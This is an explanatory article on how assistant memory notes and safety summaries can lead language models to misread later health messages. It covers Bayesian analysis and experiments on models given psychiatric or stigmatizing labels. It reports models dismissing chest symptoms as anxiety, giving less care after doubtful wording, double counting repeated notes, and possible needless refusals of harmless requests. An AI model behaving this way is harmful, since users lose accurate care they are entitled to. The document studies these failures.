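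The reworded note sometimes keeps the user's doubt. In Garimella's sample, one note recorded that a user believed they might have antisocial personality disorder. Other notes contained exact lists of psychiatric drugs with their doses. Garimella calls the audit a first pass, and a language model did most of the reading.

Neither study measured how often a note about health turns a past problem into a current one or drops an "I think". GPT-4o could rate a note as a fair paraphrase even if the date was missing. To catch these errors later, a reader would need a record of the note's *provenance*: who said it, when, in what words, and whether the user stated it or the software inferred it.

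### Storage

An accurate note can go out of date. OpenAI's example is a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is wrong by Sunday. The background process that now compiles ChatGPT's memory is meant to deal with this. It writes and keeps revising a continuous profile, divided into categories such as work and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. When a user comes home from a trip, ChatGPT should stop recommending restaurants at the destination.

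Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that the memory's accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026 in OpenAI's internal tests. That is still about 25 percentage points short of full accuracy.

Information about health problems is probably harder to keep current than information about parties and trips, which have an end date. Panic attacks can stop, and few people would open a chat to report that they haven't had one lately, so the background process gets no new information. It may also be harder to trace a sentence in a profile compiled from many chats back to the original remark, whereas each note in the old list came from one message.

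### Retrieval and insertion

When the user asks a new question, the software can insert all the notes or only some of them. Pulipaka and colleagues report that assistants usually seem to insert the same set of notes at the start of every conversation. They infer this from hidden instructions that people have extracted from the products. OpenAI describes a more selective process, in which ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the response.

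Bi-Mem is an example of selection. A second model, called an embedding model and written $\phi$, turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system then scores every stored note $x$ against the new question $q$:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{sim}(\phi(q), \phi(x))$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The system takes the 15 to 40 highest-scoring notes, depending on the setting. If one of these is a single fact, the system also adds the scene that the fact belongs to. A question that retrieved any of the facts about Caroline's past would therefore also bring in the sentence that describes her as seeking support.

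A high score means that a note is on the same subject as the question, not that it is true or still current. A message about a tight chest would probably retrieve "has panic attacks", but might well miss a separate note that last spring was a bad time and life is calmer now, because that note mentions neither panic nor chests. The software can therefore save the context that would have qualified the label and still fail to retrieve it.

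In a later conversation, the model receives a short statement about the user, followed by the user's new question. It usually doesn't receive the old conversation, so it can't check whether the statement was a fair summary. According to OpenAI's privacy policy for its health features, ChatGPT Health, which has its own memory, can also use notes saved in the main account. So if a user makes a passing remark while asking about sleep, the model can receive a note of it when the user later asks about a symptom.

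### Safety summaries

Safety summaries, which OpenAI announced on 14 May 2026, go through much the same steps. With a summary in its context, ChatGPT may try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or direct the user to safer alternatives. Mental health experts advised the company on when to create a summary and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI doesn't say how long that is, so a user can't tell whether a summary lasts for days or months.

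OpenAI tested the summaries on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. In tests that ran across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no rates from before or after the change. If the 39% is a relative improvement, the share of safe responses could have risen from 20% to 28%, or from 70% to 97%.

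These results also don't show how often ChatGPT is cautious when it shouldn't be. OpenAI designed the test conversations to imitate high-risk situations, so caution was the right response, and a system that treated every user as suicidal could score very well. Judging the summaries also requires knowing how often the system writes one about someone who isn't at risk. The announcement doesn't give that rate, the number of users who have a summary, or how often a summary leads ChatGPT to refuse a harmless request.

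In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The company concludes that they were "generally accurate", which may be right, but an average can hide serious errors. The accuracy score would be about 4.34 if a third of the summaries got a 5 and the rest a 4, but also if five in six were perfect and one in six got the lowest possible score. The announcement doesn't describe what kinds of errors lowered the accuracy score. If a summary turned a past crisis into a present one, as happened to Caroline's struggle, it could be highly relevant to safety and still wrong about the most important fact, whether the user is in crisis now.

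In a test closer to the question of false flags, OpenAI added safety context to ordinary conversations. The responses remained "broadly comparable", and users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without it. This is some evidence that a summary won't make help with a cover letter worse. It is weaker evidence about someone with a summary on file who has toothache and asks how much paracetamol is safe, because few everyday chats are like that and they would have little effect on the average. Users comparing two answers about a symptom also usually can't tell which one overlooked the real cause.

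### What users can see and delete

The three best-known assistants treat health information differently. Claude, made by Anthropic, doesn't save it by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can turn on memory for sensitive topics, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves sensitive information. If they turn the setting off again, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude never saves some kinds of information, such as criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks.

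Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. If Memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers. People who don't want this can use a temporary chat or delete the chat that contains the information. ChatGPT's current rules are closer to Gemini's than to Claude's.

Claude's default would have kept the note about panic attacks out of its memory. The remark would still be in the original chat, however, and on paid plans Claude can search a user's past chats when asked. Anthropic's help page does not list health among the limits on that search. The default also means that someone with a serious heart condition has to mention it again in each new conversation or find the setting that changes the default.

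All three companies let users view, edit and delete what the assistant remembers, but ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out details that the system still uses, and the list of sources below an answer may not show everything that shaped it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting its source. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the information can still influence an answer that never mentions it. If it can, the option would make overshadowing harder to notice, because the user would see the old label less often.

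In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved note can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, the user has to delete the note, the original chat and anything else that contains the fact, such as an uploaded file. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days. Gemini deletes chats automatically after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, but if human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

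Users have even less control over safety summaries. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that limited safety context from earlier conversations may apply even in a temporary chat with personalisation switched off. OpenAI's help pages on memory and temporary chats explain how to correct or delete memory notes, but not safety summaries. Someone with a mistaken summary may not know it exists. Keeping summaries hidden could prevent a person planning to hurt somebody from deleting the warning, but that reason is weaker when the user was asking about a friend.

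Memory controls also help only people who know that the assistant remembers past conversations. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students or graduates in their twenties. Several believed an assistant's memory lasted only for a single conversation, and one wasn't sure it had a memory at all. Someone who thinks every chat starts fresh has no reason to tell the assistant that their panic attacks ended a year ago.

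Another option is to avoid creating the note. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewords a message before the user sends it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test with 36 messages, human annotators judged the answers to be still about as useful in roughly nine cases out of ten. This would work less well for a symptom, because a good answer about chest tightness depends on who has it and when it comes on.

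### Trusted Contact

The labels affect what ChatGPT writes to the user, but a conversation about suicide can also lead OpenAI to alert another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users name someone, such as a friend or relative, as their contact. That person has a week to accept the role. If automated monitoring detects what may be a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them.

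A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no part of the chat. The sample message in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the system may have misread the conversation and the alert may not reflect how the person feels at that moment.

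A false alarm here could be embarrassing or worse, since a relative may keep treating the user as suicidal long after the misunderstanding. But the alert process has safeguards that OpenAI doesn't describe for safety summaries. The user has signed up for it and learns of the concern before anyone else, and a person reviews the case before the alert goes out. OpenAI doesn't say whether an earlier safety summary can contribute to an alert, or whether the reviewers see one. If they do, it could influence how they read an ambiguous new message, much as a psychiatric history can influence a doctor.

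## How a stored label changes what later statements seem to prove

A true label can rightly change how an assistant reads a message, as the note about panic attacks does when the user reports a tight chest on the stairs. Overshadowing therefore involves a further error. Probability theory helps identify that error because it shows how much a label should change a conclusion.

### Bayes' rule and the tight chest

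Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change the odds between two explanations. If $H$ is a heart problem, $A$ is anxiety and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid A)}$$

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing it, which come from *base rates*, or how common each cause is in the group the person belongs to. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, or how much more probable the evidence is if the heart is the cause than if anxiety is.

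The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that when people tell an assistant about a tight chest, anxiety is the cause four times as often as the heart, so the odds start at 4:1 for anxiety. This user's chest tightens when they climb stairs. Suppose that tightness starts during exertion six times as often when the heart is the cause as when anxiety is. The odds become 4:6, so the probability that the heart is the cause is 60%.

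If the note about panic attacks doubles the odds for anxiety, they start at 8:1. The detail about the stairs changes them to 8:6, which makes the probability of a heart problem 43%. Given these figures, an assistant would be right to call panic slightly more likely than a heart problem. Doctors also have good reason to take a history of panic seriously. According to *The effects of 5-HT on vascular endothelial dysfunction in patients with panic disorder*, studies have found that more than 20% of patients in emergency cardiac care have panic disorder and no heart disease.

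| How the assistant uses the evidence | Odds, anxiety : heart | Probability of a heart cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the note | 4 : 6 | 60% |
| Counts the note once | 8 : 6 | 43% |
| Counts the note three times | 32 : 6 | 16% |
| Counts the note three times and cuts the weight of exertion to 2:1 | 32 : 2 | 6% |

Proper use of the note accounts for the fall from 60% to 43%. The rest of the fall, from 43% to 6%, is error.

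Whether the assistant should double the odds because of the note depends on what the user originally said. The tentative remark about panic attacks during a house move should raise them less than a psychiatrist's diagnosis would, but the assistant could have stored either as "User has panic attacks".

### Counting the same remark more than once

Doubling the odds for each note is correct only if each note adds new information. Three notes that all come from one remark about moving house should double the odds only once. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

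An assistant's memory can easily hold several copies of the same remark. A user's comment about panic attacks may be stored in a saved note, in a profile compiled from many chats, and in the original chat. If the assistant mentions the panic attacks in a reply and the software saves part of that reply, that creates a fourth copy.

Current models differ in how well they avoid counting the same evidence twice. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models small puzzles in which two sources each issued three reports about a hidden fact. The prompt gave the probability that a report was right, which reports shared a source, and how closely they depended on it, so each puzzle had an exact answer. When a source's three reports were complete duplicates, together they should have counted as one report. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly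 that weight, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted them as 2.9 reports.

Telling the model to count each source once can help or hurt, depending on how the reports' errors are related. When Shao and colleagues tried this remedy, it helped Haiku with duplicate reports. But when the reports shared a source and made their errors independently, it made Opus and Sol worse, because they followed the instruction and ignored good evidence. Reports can also be partly dependent. With a modest correlation of 0.3 between the reports' errors, three agreeing reports were worth 1.7 independent ones. If a user mentions panic attacks in March and again in June, the two remarks are probably also partly dependent, so together they provide more evidence than one remark but less than two independent reports.

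Duplicates may be persuasive because they seem to come from different places. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models news reports containing false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. When all three copies came from a single outlet, it accepted none. The larger phi4 accepted 21% after one report, 62% after three copies from one outlet, and 90% after three copies from different outlets. If assistants behave the same way, a remark that reaches the model through a memory note, an uploaded file and a connected email account will look better supported than the same remark pasted three times into one list.

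Metales and colleagues also tried adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The two small models mostly ignored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had accepted 64% of the false claims when given a single report, accepted none after reading the note. Reprints of one story are worth as much as the story, so the rate should have returned to about 64%. Accepting none was more accurate only because the claims were false. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so such a note could also lead a model to disregard an accurate label. All four models tested are now well behind the best ones.

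Training can help with this. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two small models by passing one observation through a chain of reports that only repeated it. Repeats add no evidence, so the models' odds should not have changed. After eight repeats, models with ordinary training on the task had shifted their odds by a factor of nearly three on average. Models also trained to give the same answer whenever the underlying evidence was the same shifted theirs by about a tenth, and they still responded to new observations.

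Those prompts stated which reports were repeats. A memory note usually doesn't include its source, so even a model that accounts perfectly for dependence between reports may be unable to distinguish three notes based on one remark from three based on separate remarks.

### Discounting evidence for another cause

In the example, exertion favoured a heart problem over panic by 6:1. A reader who already favours panic can find reasons to lower that figure. Climbing stairs speeds up the heart, a racing heart can frighten someone who has had panic attacks, and fright can tighten the chest.

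This may well be true of some people, so a somewhat lower ratio could be justified for this user. The right ratio depends on how often people with panic attacks get tightness that starts on the stairs, compared with people with narrowed arteries. If the assistant lowers the ratio only because panic already seems likely, it has used the note a second time. This is hard to notice because the reasoning sounds medical. With the note counted once, cutting the ratio for exertion to 2:1 lowers the probability of a heart problem from 43% to 20%, almost as low as counting the note three times.

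*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) mathematically models this habit, which psychologists call confirmatory bias. A person who must decide between two hypotheses starts out neutral and receives a series of signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability $\theta > 1/2$. Once the person leans towards a hypothesis, they misread each signal against it as a signal for it with probability $q$, without knowing it. They otherwise follow Bayes' rule correctly.

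Suppose the heart is the true cause and the person leans towards anxiety. They will take a signal as pointing to anxiety if it really does, which has probability $1-\theta$, or if it points to the heart and they misread it, which has probability $\theta q$. If

$$(1-\theta) + \theta q > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

then more than half of what they perceive supports anxiety, and further evidence will on average make them surer of the wrong answer. They may never recover, however much evidence arrives. The bias doesn't have to be large. If each signal is right 60% of the time, misreading a little more than one in six of the contrary signals is enough.

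Rabin and Schrag also show that the hypothesis a person favours can be more likely wrong than right. Suppose signals are right 75% of the time, and a person misreads half of those that contradict the hypothesis they favour. They perceive three signals for anxiety and then two for the heart. Anxiety is ahead by one signal, so they consider it 75% likely. An observer who knew about the bias would count the first signal as 3:1 for anxiety, because the person had no leaning when they read it. The next two would count only 1.4:1 each, because the person would often have read them that way regardless. The two signals for the heart would keep their full 3:1, because someone who leans towards anxiety doesn't misread in that direction. The observer would conclude that anxiety is about 40% likely.

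In Rabin and Schrag's model, a person's first leaning comes from whichever signal arrives first. A stored label supplies a leaning before the user types anything, so the assistant can misread even the first sentence. But the model assumes that people misread every contrary signal equally often, while real evidence varies in how easy it is to misread. A worried description of a tight chest is much easier to mistake for a sign of anxiety than an abnormal heart tracing is. This may be why, in the experiment by Isbell and colleagues, a mention of depression had no detectable effect on physicians who ordered many tests. An assistant that works only from the user's description has mostly evidence that is easy to misread.

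### One condition does not exclude another

A person can have both anxiety and a heart problem, but odds of 8:6 leave out that possibility. *Panic attack triggering myocardial ischemia documented by myocardial perfusion imaging study*, a 2012 case report, describes a patient whose panic attack set off a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. It also lists symptoms that the two conditions share, such as chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath. If the invented odds were 8 for anxiety alone, 6 for the heart alone and 2 for both, the heart would be involved in half of all cases, not 43%.

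This error resembles a valid inference. When two causes could each produce a symptom, learning that one is present makes the other less likely, because the first already explains the symptom. But if the two conditions arise independently, this only lowers the probability of heart disease back towards that person's base rate. Even if the assistant were certain that the user was having a panic attack, the user would still be as likely to have heart disease as they were before their chest tightened.

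For people with mental illness, that base rate tends to be higher than average. Ali, Santomauro and colleagues (2023), in *Schizophrenia as a risk factor for cardiovascular and metabolic health outcomes*, estimate that people with schizophrenia have 2.36 times the usual risk of dying from ischaemic heart disease, which narrowed arteries cause. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) considers people with symptoms of mental illness to be at high cardiovascular risk even without a diagnosed disorder. *Anxiety, a significant risk factor for coronary artery disease* followed people for ten years and found that those with panic disorder were more likely to develop the disease. Early, unnoticed heart disease may have caused some of the anxiety, but either way, the note about panic is a reason to consider heart disease in the user on the stairs.

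A label can therefore change both sides of the odds. If a history of panic made a panic attack three times as likely and heart disease one and a half times as likely, the odds of a panic attack relative to heart disease would double, as in the example. A label that raised the rate of heart disease but not the rate of harmless chest pain would shift the odds towards heart disease. For some stored diagnoses, an assistant that uses the label correctly should therefore treat a tight chest as more concerning than an assistant with no memory would. *A psychiatric reading of ESC consensus and EPA "Whole Person Health"* proposes that severe mental illness should itself trigger a cardiovascular assessment.

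The base rate is hard to get right because overshadowing may have distorted the records it comes from. *Temporal trends in associations between severe mental illness and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a 2022 review, found that people with schizophrenia were less likely than others to have a diagnosis of coronary heart disease, although Ali and colleagues found that they die of it more often. Differences between the underlying studies may explain part of this discrepancy. The review also notes that several studies counted only diagnoses made in hospital, so they could have missed people who died of undiagnosed heart disease. A model that learned its base rates from such records would underestimate the danger to the patients doctors had most often overlooked.

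### When the less likely cause is the dangerous one

An assistant with an accurate probability can still go wrong if it acts only on the most likely explanation. At 43%, anxiety is the more likely explanation, but what the user should do also depends on how much harm each mistake would cause.

Let $p$ be the probability of a heart cause, $B$ the benefit of seeing a doctor if the heart is the cause, and $C$ the cost of a wasted visit if it isn't. Seeing a doctor is worthwhile when

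$$pB > (1-p)C$$

If $B$ is fifty times $C$, another invented figure, the advice is worth giving whenever $p$ is above about 2%. Every row of the table is above that threshold, including the last. Even an assistant that had counted the note three times and dismissed the detail about the stairs should tell this user to see a doctor, because 6% is a high probability for something that can kill.

This makes the error the easiest of the four to guard against, since the assistant only has to ask whether a dangerous explanation is still plausible, without working out which notes are copies or exactly how much exertion should count. But if the note counted five times, with exertion still at 2:1, the probability of a heart problem would fall to 1.5%, and the same rule would lead the assistant to recommend staying at home. The probability also affects how urgent the advice sounds, such as whether the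 assistant says "mention it at your next appointment" or "see someone today".

If an assistant applied a threshold this low to every vague ache, it would send many people to the doctor unnecessarily, and users might start ignoring the advice. Tightness brought on by exertion is specific enough to avoid most of that problem.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose the user writes that the tightness "feels nothing like my panic attacks". An assistant could take this as a sign of anxiety, since people often fear they are having a heart attack during a panic attack. Whether the statement is evidence of anxiety depends on whether people say it more often when panic is the cause than when the heart is.

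Someone who has had panic attacks knows what they feel like, so a remark that this feels different probably points to a heart problem. If, again with invented figures, 50% of such users would say it when the heart was the cause and 20% when panic was, the likelihood ratio is 2.5, and the probability of a heart problem rises from 43% to 65%. The remark could count towards panic only if people said it more often during panic attacks than during heart trouble, and then "this feels exactly like my panic attacks" would have to count towards the heart. An assistant that takes both remarks as signs of panic isn't using either as evidence.

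The general principle is known as conservation of expected evidence. For any hypothesis $R$ and any piece of evidence $D$ that might or might not turn up,

$$P(R) = P(R \mid D)\,P(D) + P(R \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)$$

The probability before seeing the evidence must equal the average of the probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. So if $D$ would raise the probability, its absence must lower it.

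In another example with invented figures, 20% of users with a stored risk flag are at risk of suicide, and the assistant asks them about suicidal thoughts. Of those at risk, 60% deny having such thoughts, as do 90% of those not at risk. The others say yes or give no clear answer. Out of 100 flagged users, 12 who are at risk and 72 who aren't will deny it, so a denial lowers the risk to 12 in 84, or 14%. Among the 16 who don't deny it, 8 are at risk, or 50%. Weighted by the size of each group, these two risks must average to the original 20%.

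A denial can raise the estimated risk only if people at risk deny it more often than everyone else. If 95% of them did, against 90% of the rest, a denial would raise the estimate from 20% to 21%, but any other response would lower it to 11%. The assistant would then have to lower its estimate even for users who said they were at risk.

People do reason this way about denials and silences. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* quotes the Californian politician Earl Warren, who was asked in 1942 about the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans. Warren called it "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", but he would almost certainly have treated sabotage as a sign of danger too. Rosenhan's story of a nurse who charted note-taking as a behaviour would be a milder case, if it happened as he told it.

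He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the principle to test language models. If a model updates properly, nobody should be able to predict from its starting belief which way it will move. They had a second model rate how strongly each model believed something at the start of its reasoning and at the end, and then measured whether the starting belief $b$ predicted the change:

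$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ should be zero. In tests by He and colleagues, it was commonly positive in forecasting, in judging academic papers and in questions of value, so models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. A positive coefficient could also come from models that start cautiously and become more definite as they work. But where the researchers could check answers, higher scores went with lower accuracy, so initial caution probably isn't the whole explanation. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

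### Concealed suicidal intent

A fall from 20% to 14% is small, as it should be when the risk is suicide. *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021) reviewed 22 papers and found that about half of people with suicidal thoughts denied them in interviews. About half of those who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in the previous week or month. Obegi concludes that a denial alone is not enough to judge someone's risk.

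The findings don't support treating denial as a warning sign, because they show how many people at risk deny it, not how likely someone who denies it is to be at risk. In the invented example, 12 of the 20 people at risk denied it, yet a person who denied it was less likely to be at risk than the average flagged user. Most suicide attempts and deaths occur among patients who deny suicidal thoughts when screened, according to *Predicting suicide attempts among soldiers who deny suicidal ideation*, by Bernecker, Zuromski and colleagues. This can be true simply because far more people deny such thoughts than report them.

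The ratio in real data is close to the invented one. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies and found that 41% of people who later died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts, against 14% of those who did not. Not expressing them therefore multiplies the odds of suicide by 59/86, or about 0.69. Among psychiatric patients the figure is 0.67, the same ratio as 60% against 90%. In other settings it is about 0.81, which would lower a 20% risk only to 17%. Disclosure changes the odds more, multiplying them by about 2.9 across all the studies.

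These figures vary widely between studies. They also describe a slightly different situation, because some of the people who expressed no suicidal thoughts may never have been asked, and many studies followed people for years. Suicidal thoughts can come and go within days, so a truthful "no" in January is weak evidence of whether the person will have them in June.

How much a denial proves also depends on what happens to people who say yes. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study in which 70% of therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts said they feared practical consequences, mainly being hospitalized against their will. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) mentions a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them by telephone less than 24 hours later. People may likewise be franker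 with an assistant than with a caller. But if users come to expect that a yes will lead to a lasting flag or a message to a relative, more of those at risk will say no, and each denial will be weaker evidence of safety. If people at risk denied it as often as everyone else, a denial would leave the estimated risk unchanged at 20%.

A user who writes "don't worry, I'm not going to do anything" when nobody has asked may be at more risk than one who never raises the subject, because people without suicidal thoughts rarely think to deny them. An assistant can consistently treat such a denial as a warning sign as long as it also treats never raising the subject as slightly reassuring. It has to know whether the user volunteered the denial or was answering its question, and a note saying "User denies suicidal thoughts" would not record this.

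The case for trusting a stored label over a denial is strongest when the two disagree about the past. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* examined more than 23,000 hospital encounters with children and teenagers and found 74 in which a patient who had earlier disclosed a suicide attempt denied ever having made one. These denials were more common when the patient had come in for a medical complaint than for a psychiatric one. If the earlier disclosure was accurate, the denial is false, whereas a patient who reports suicidal thoughts and later denies having them may no longer have them.

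A label is less certain to be correct when it comes from an assistant's notes, because the software may have recorded a question about someone else as a fact about the user. If the user says that the old message was about their sister, the assistant could check this explanation against the original wording, if it is still available.

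## What experiments show about language models given a label

Researchers can test whether a label misleads a language model by giving the model the same text with and without the label and comparing its answers. They have tried this with a history of trauma, disparaging words in medical notes, and a one-sentence disclosure of a mental health condition. The answers often changed, but a label that strongly affected one kind of answer sometimes had almost no effect on another.

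### A trauma that came after the symptoms

Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, set out to measure diagnostic overshadowing directly. They used two short cases from an earlier study of clinicians, one about an adult with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and the other about an adult with a substance use disorder. Some versions also mentioned a trauma, either a serious car accident or a sexual assault by a coworker, and stated that it happened after the main symptoms began. The trauma therefore couldn't have started the symptoms, and neither case contained enough to justify a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

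The 232 clinicians in the earlier study were mostly clinical psychologists and social workers, with an average of 15 years' experience. In January 2025, the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.0, all of which are now far out of date. They ran each version of the questionnaire 20 times per model, opening a new private browser window each time so that nothing carried over.

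The clinicians and models rated how likely the person was to have each of six disorders, on a scale from 1 to 7, and chose one main diagnosis. The models rated PTSD at or close to 1 when the case included no trauma. Adding the trauma raised their average PTSD ratings by between 2.33 and about 5 points, and the sexual assault raised them more than the accident did. The trauma had much less effect on the main diagnosis. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose the right one every time. Llama's mistakes were nearly all in the OCD case with the sexual assault, where it chose PTSD in 37.5% of its answers.

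Both results are possible because the models' ratings of the correct diagnosis hardly changed, staying above 6 in every version. The models rated PTSD as a probable additional diagnosis. This is a mistake but not quite overshadowing, because they still rated the correct diagnosis highly. Some increase in the PTSD rating was reasonable, since survivors of an assault are more likely than other people to have PTSD. But Wislocki and colleagues cite estimates that around 90% of people go through a trauma at some point, and far fewer develop a disorder from it. A PTSD rating of 6 is therefore much too high for someone whose symptoms don't support the diagnosis. In a conversation, a user with OCD might get advice about trauma mixed in with the advice they need.

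The clinicians chose the wrong main diagnosis far more often than the models did.

| Case | Later trauma | Clinicians who chose the right diagnosis | Model answers with the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCD | Car accident | 64% | 100% |
| OCD | Sexual assault | 46% | 91% |
| Substance use | Car accident | 93% | 100% |
| Substance use | Sexual assault | 84% | 99% |

The gap was sometimes even larger for treatment. In the substance use case that included the sexual assault, 38% of clinicians chose the right treatment, while 99% of the models' answers were right.

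Wislocki and colleagues conclude that the models were generally less biased than the clinicians. That is true of the diagnoses they chose, but the models' PTSD ratings were clearly lower than the clinicians' in only one of four comparisons. In the OCD case with the sexual assault, the average ratings were 5.65 for the models and 5.78 for the clinicians. The comparison also covers only versions with a trauma, so some of the clinicians who chose the wrong diagnosis might have chosen it even if the case had not mentioned a trauma. And 20 answers from one model to the same text are more like one person answering 20 times than 20 clinicians answering once each.

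The test was also easier than a real conversation because the models chose from a list that included the right diagnosis and were told that the trauma came after the symptoms. A model that reads an undated memory note such as "User was in a serious car accident" can't rule out the accident as the cause of a problem that began years earlier.

### Physical symptoms

In that experiment, the label and the real cause were both psychiatric. The evidence about physical symptoms is less direct, because nobody appears to have published a test that presents models with the same symptom with and without a note about panic attacks.

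Language models can attribute physical symptoms to anxiety and fail to recommend relevant tests. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) catalogues AI systems' errors in conversations with patients. In one entry, the system attributed recurrent chest tightness, unrefreshing sleep and teeth grinding to generalized anxiety disorder and didn't recommend any heart tests. In another, a patient reported a racing heart and new anxiety, and the system didn't suggest an ECG or a thyroid test. Neither entry mentions an earlier diagnosis, so a model can apparently make this mistake without a label. The catalogue can't show how often this happens or whether a label makes it more frequent.

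An experiment that varied a patient's stated gender suggests how a label could do harm. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), three models assessed a patient with persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances. Only the patient's stated gender and age changed across the seven versions of the case. The main measure was how often a model recommended going to an emergency department.

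The models gave different advice depending on gender because they first settled on a condition associated with the stated gender, then recommended whatever suited that condition. They did not treat the same illness as less urgent in women. A note about panic attacks could work in the same way. A model that had already attributed the symptoms to panic might never apply its rule about how urgently to treat a possible heart problem, even if the rule was excellent. This experiment used only one set of symptoms, though, and gender is not a health label.

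*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested whether models assess patients better as they learn more. In an emergency triage task, models decided how urgently a patient needed care at five points during a conversation between the patient and a nurse. They did no better with the later evidence than with the patient's opening complaint alone.

The result of the triage test could be bad or good for a user with a label, depending on its cause. If models rely on whatever they read first, a memory note has an advantage, because the software places it before the user's message. If they rely on the complaint because it is the reason for the visit, the complaint might outweigh the note. The complaint was also the first thing the models read in the triage test, so the result fits both explanations. An experiment could separate them by placing the same note before the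 complaint in some runs and after it in others.

### Doubt and blame in the wording of a note

The words around a label can also affect a model. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote medical notes about four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. They varied the tone of each note but kept the diagnosis the same.

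The researchers inserted up to 21 stigmatizing phrases. Seven expressed doubt about what the patient said, seven blamed the patient, and seven disparaged the patient's character. For example, the neutral note recorded that a man "still has 10/10 pain", while the version expressing doubt recorded that he "is insisting" on it. One note stated that discomfort limited an examination of his joints, while the other stated that he made a poor effort.

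Each model then chose one of four responses. For a patient with obesity and knee pain, it could continue the current treatment, order a scan, refer the patient to a surgeon, or order the scan and make the referral. The researchers gave 0 points for the first option, 50 for the second or third, and 100 for the fourth, so a lower score meant less care. They also varied the patients' names, ages, genders and, in most cases, race, which produced 1,920 prompts per model for each condition.

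The nine models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, LLaMA-4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5. The oldest came out in April 2025 and the newest in March 2026, and the leading companies have since replaced theirs. All nine tended to choose less care when given the stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence changed decisions significantly, and adding more increased the effect. Qwen's and DeepSeek's decisions changed the most and GLM's the least. The wording affected decisions far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race did.

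Doubt reduced care more than blame or disparagement did. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which no blood test or scan can confirm. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had less objective information in that case and so relied more on the tone. If so, a chatbot user is in a similar position to the fibromyalgia patient, because the assistant usually has only the user's description. The software that saves memory notes could record "this feels nothing like my panic attacks" as either "User says the tightness differs from past panic attacks" or "User insists it isn't panic". Both are fair summaries, but the second expresses the kind of doubt that reduced care the most.

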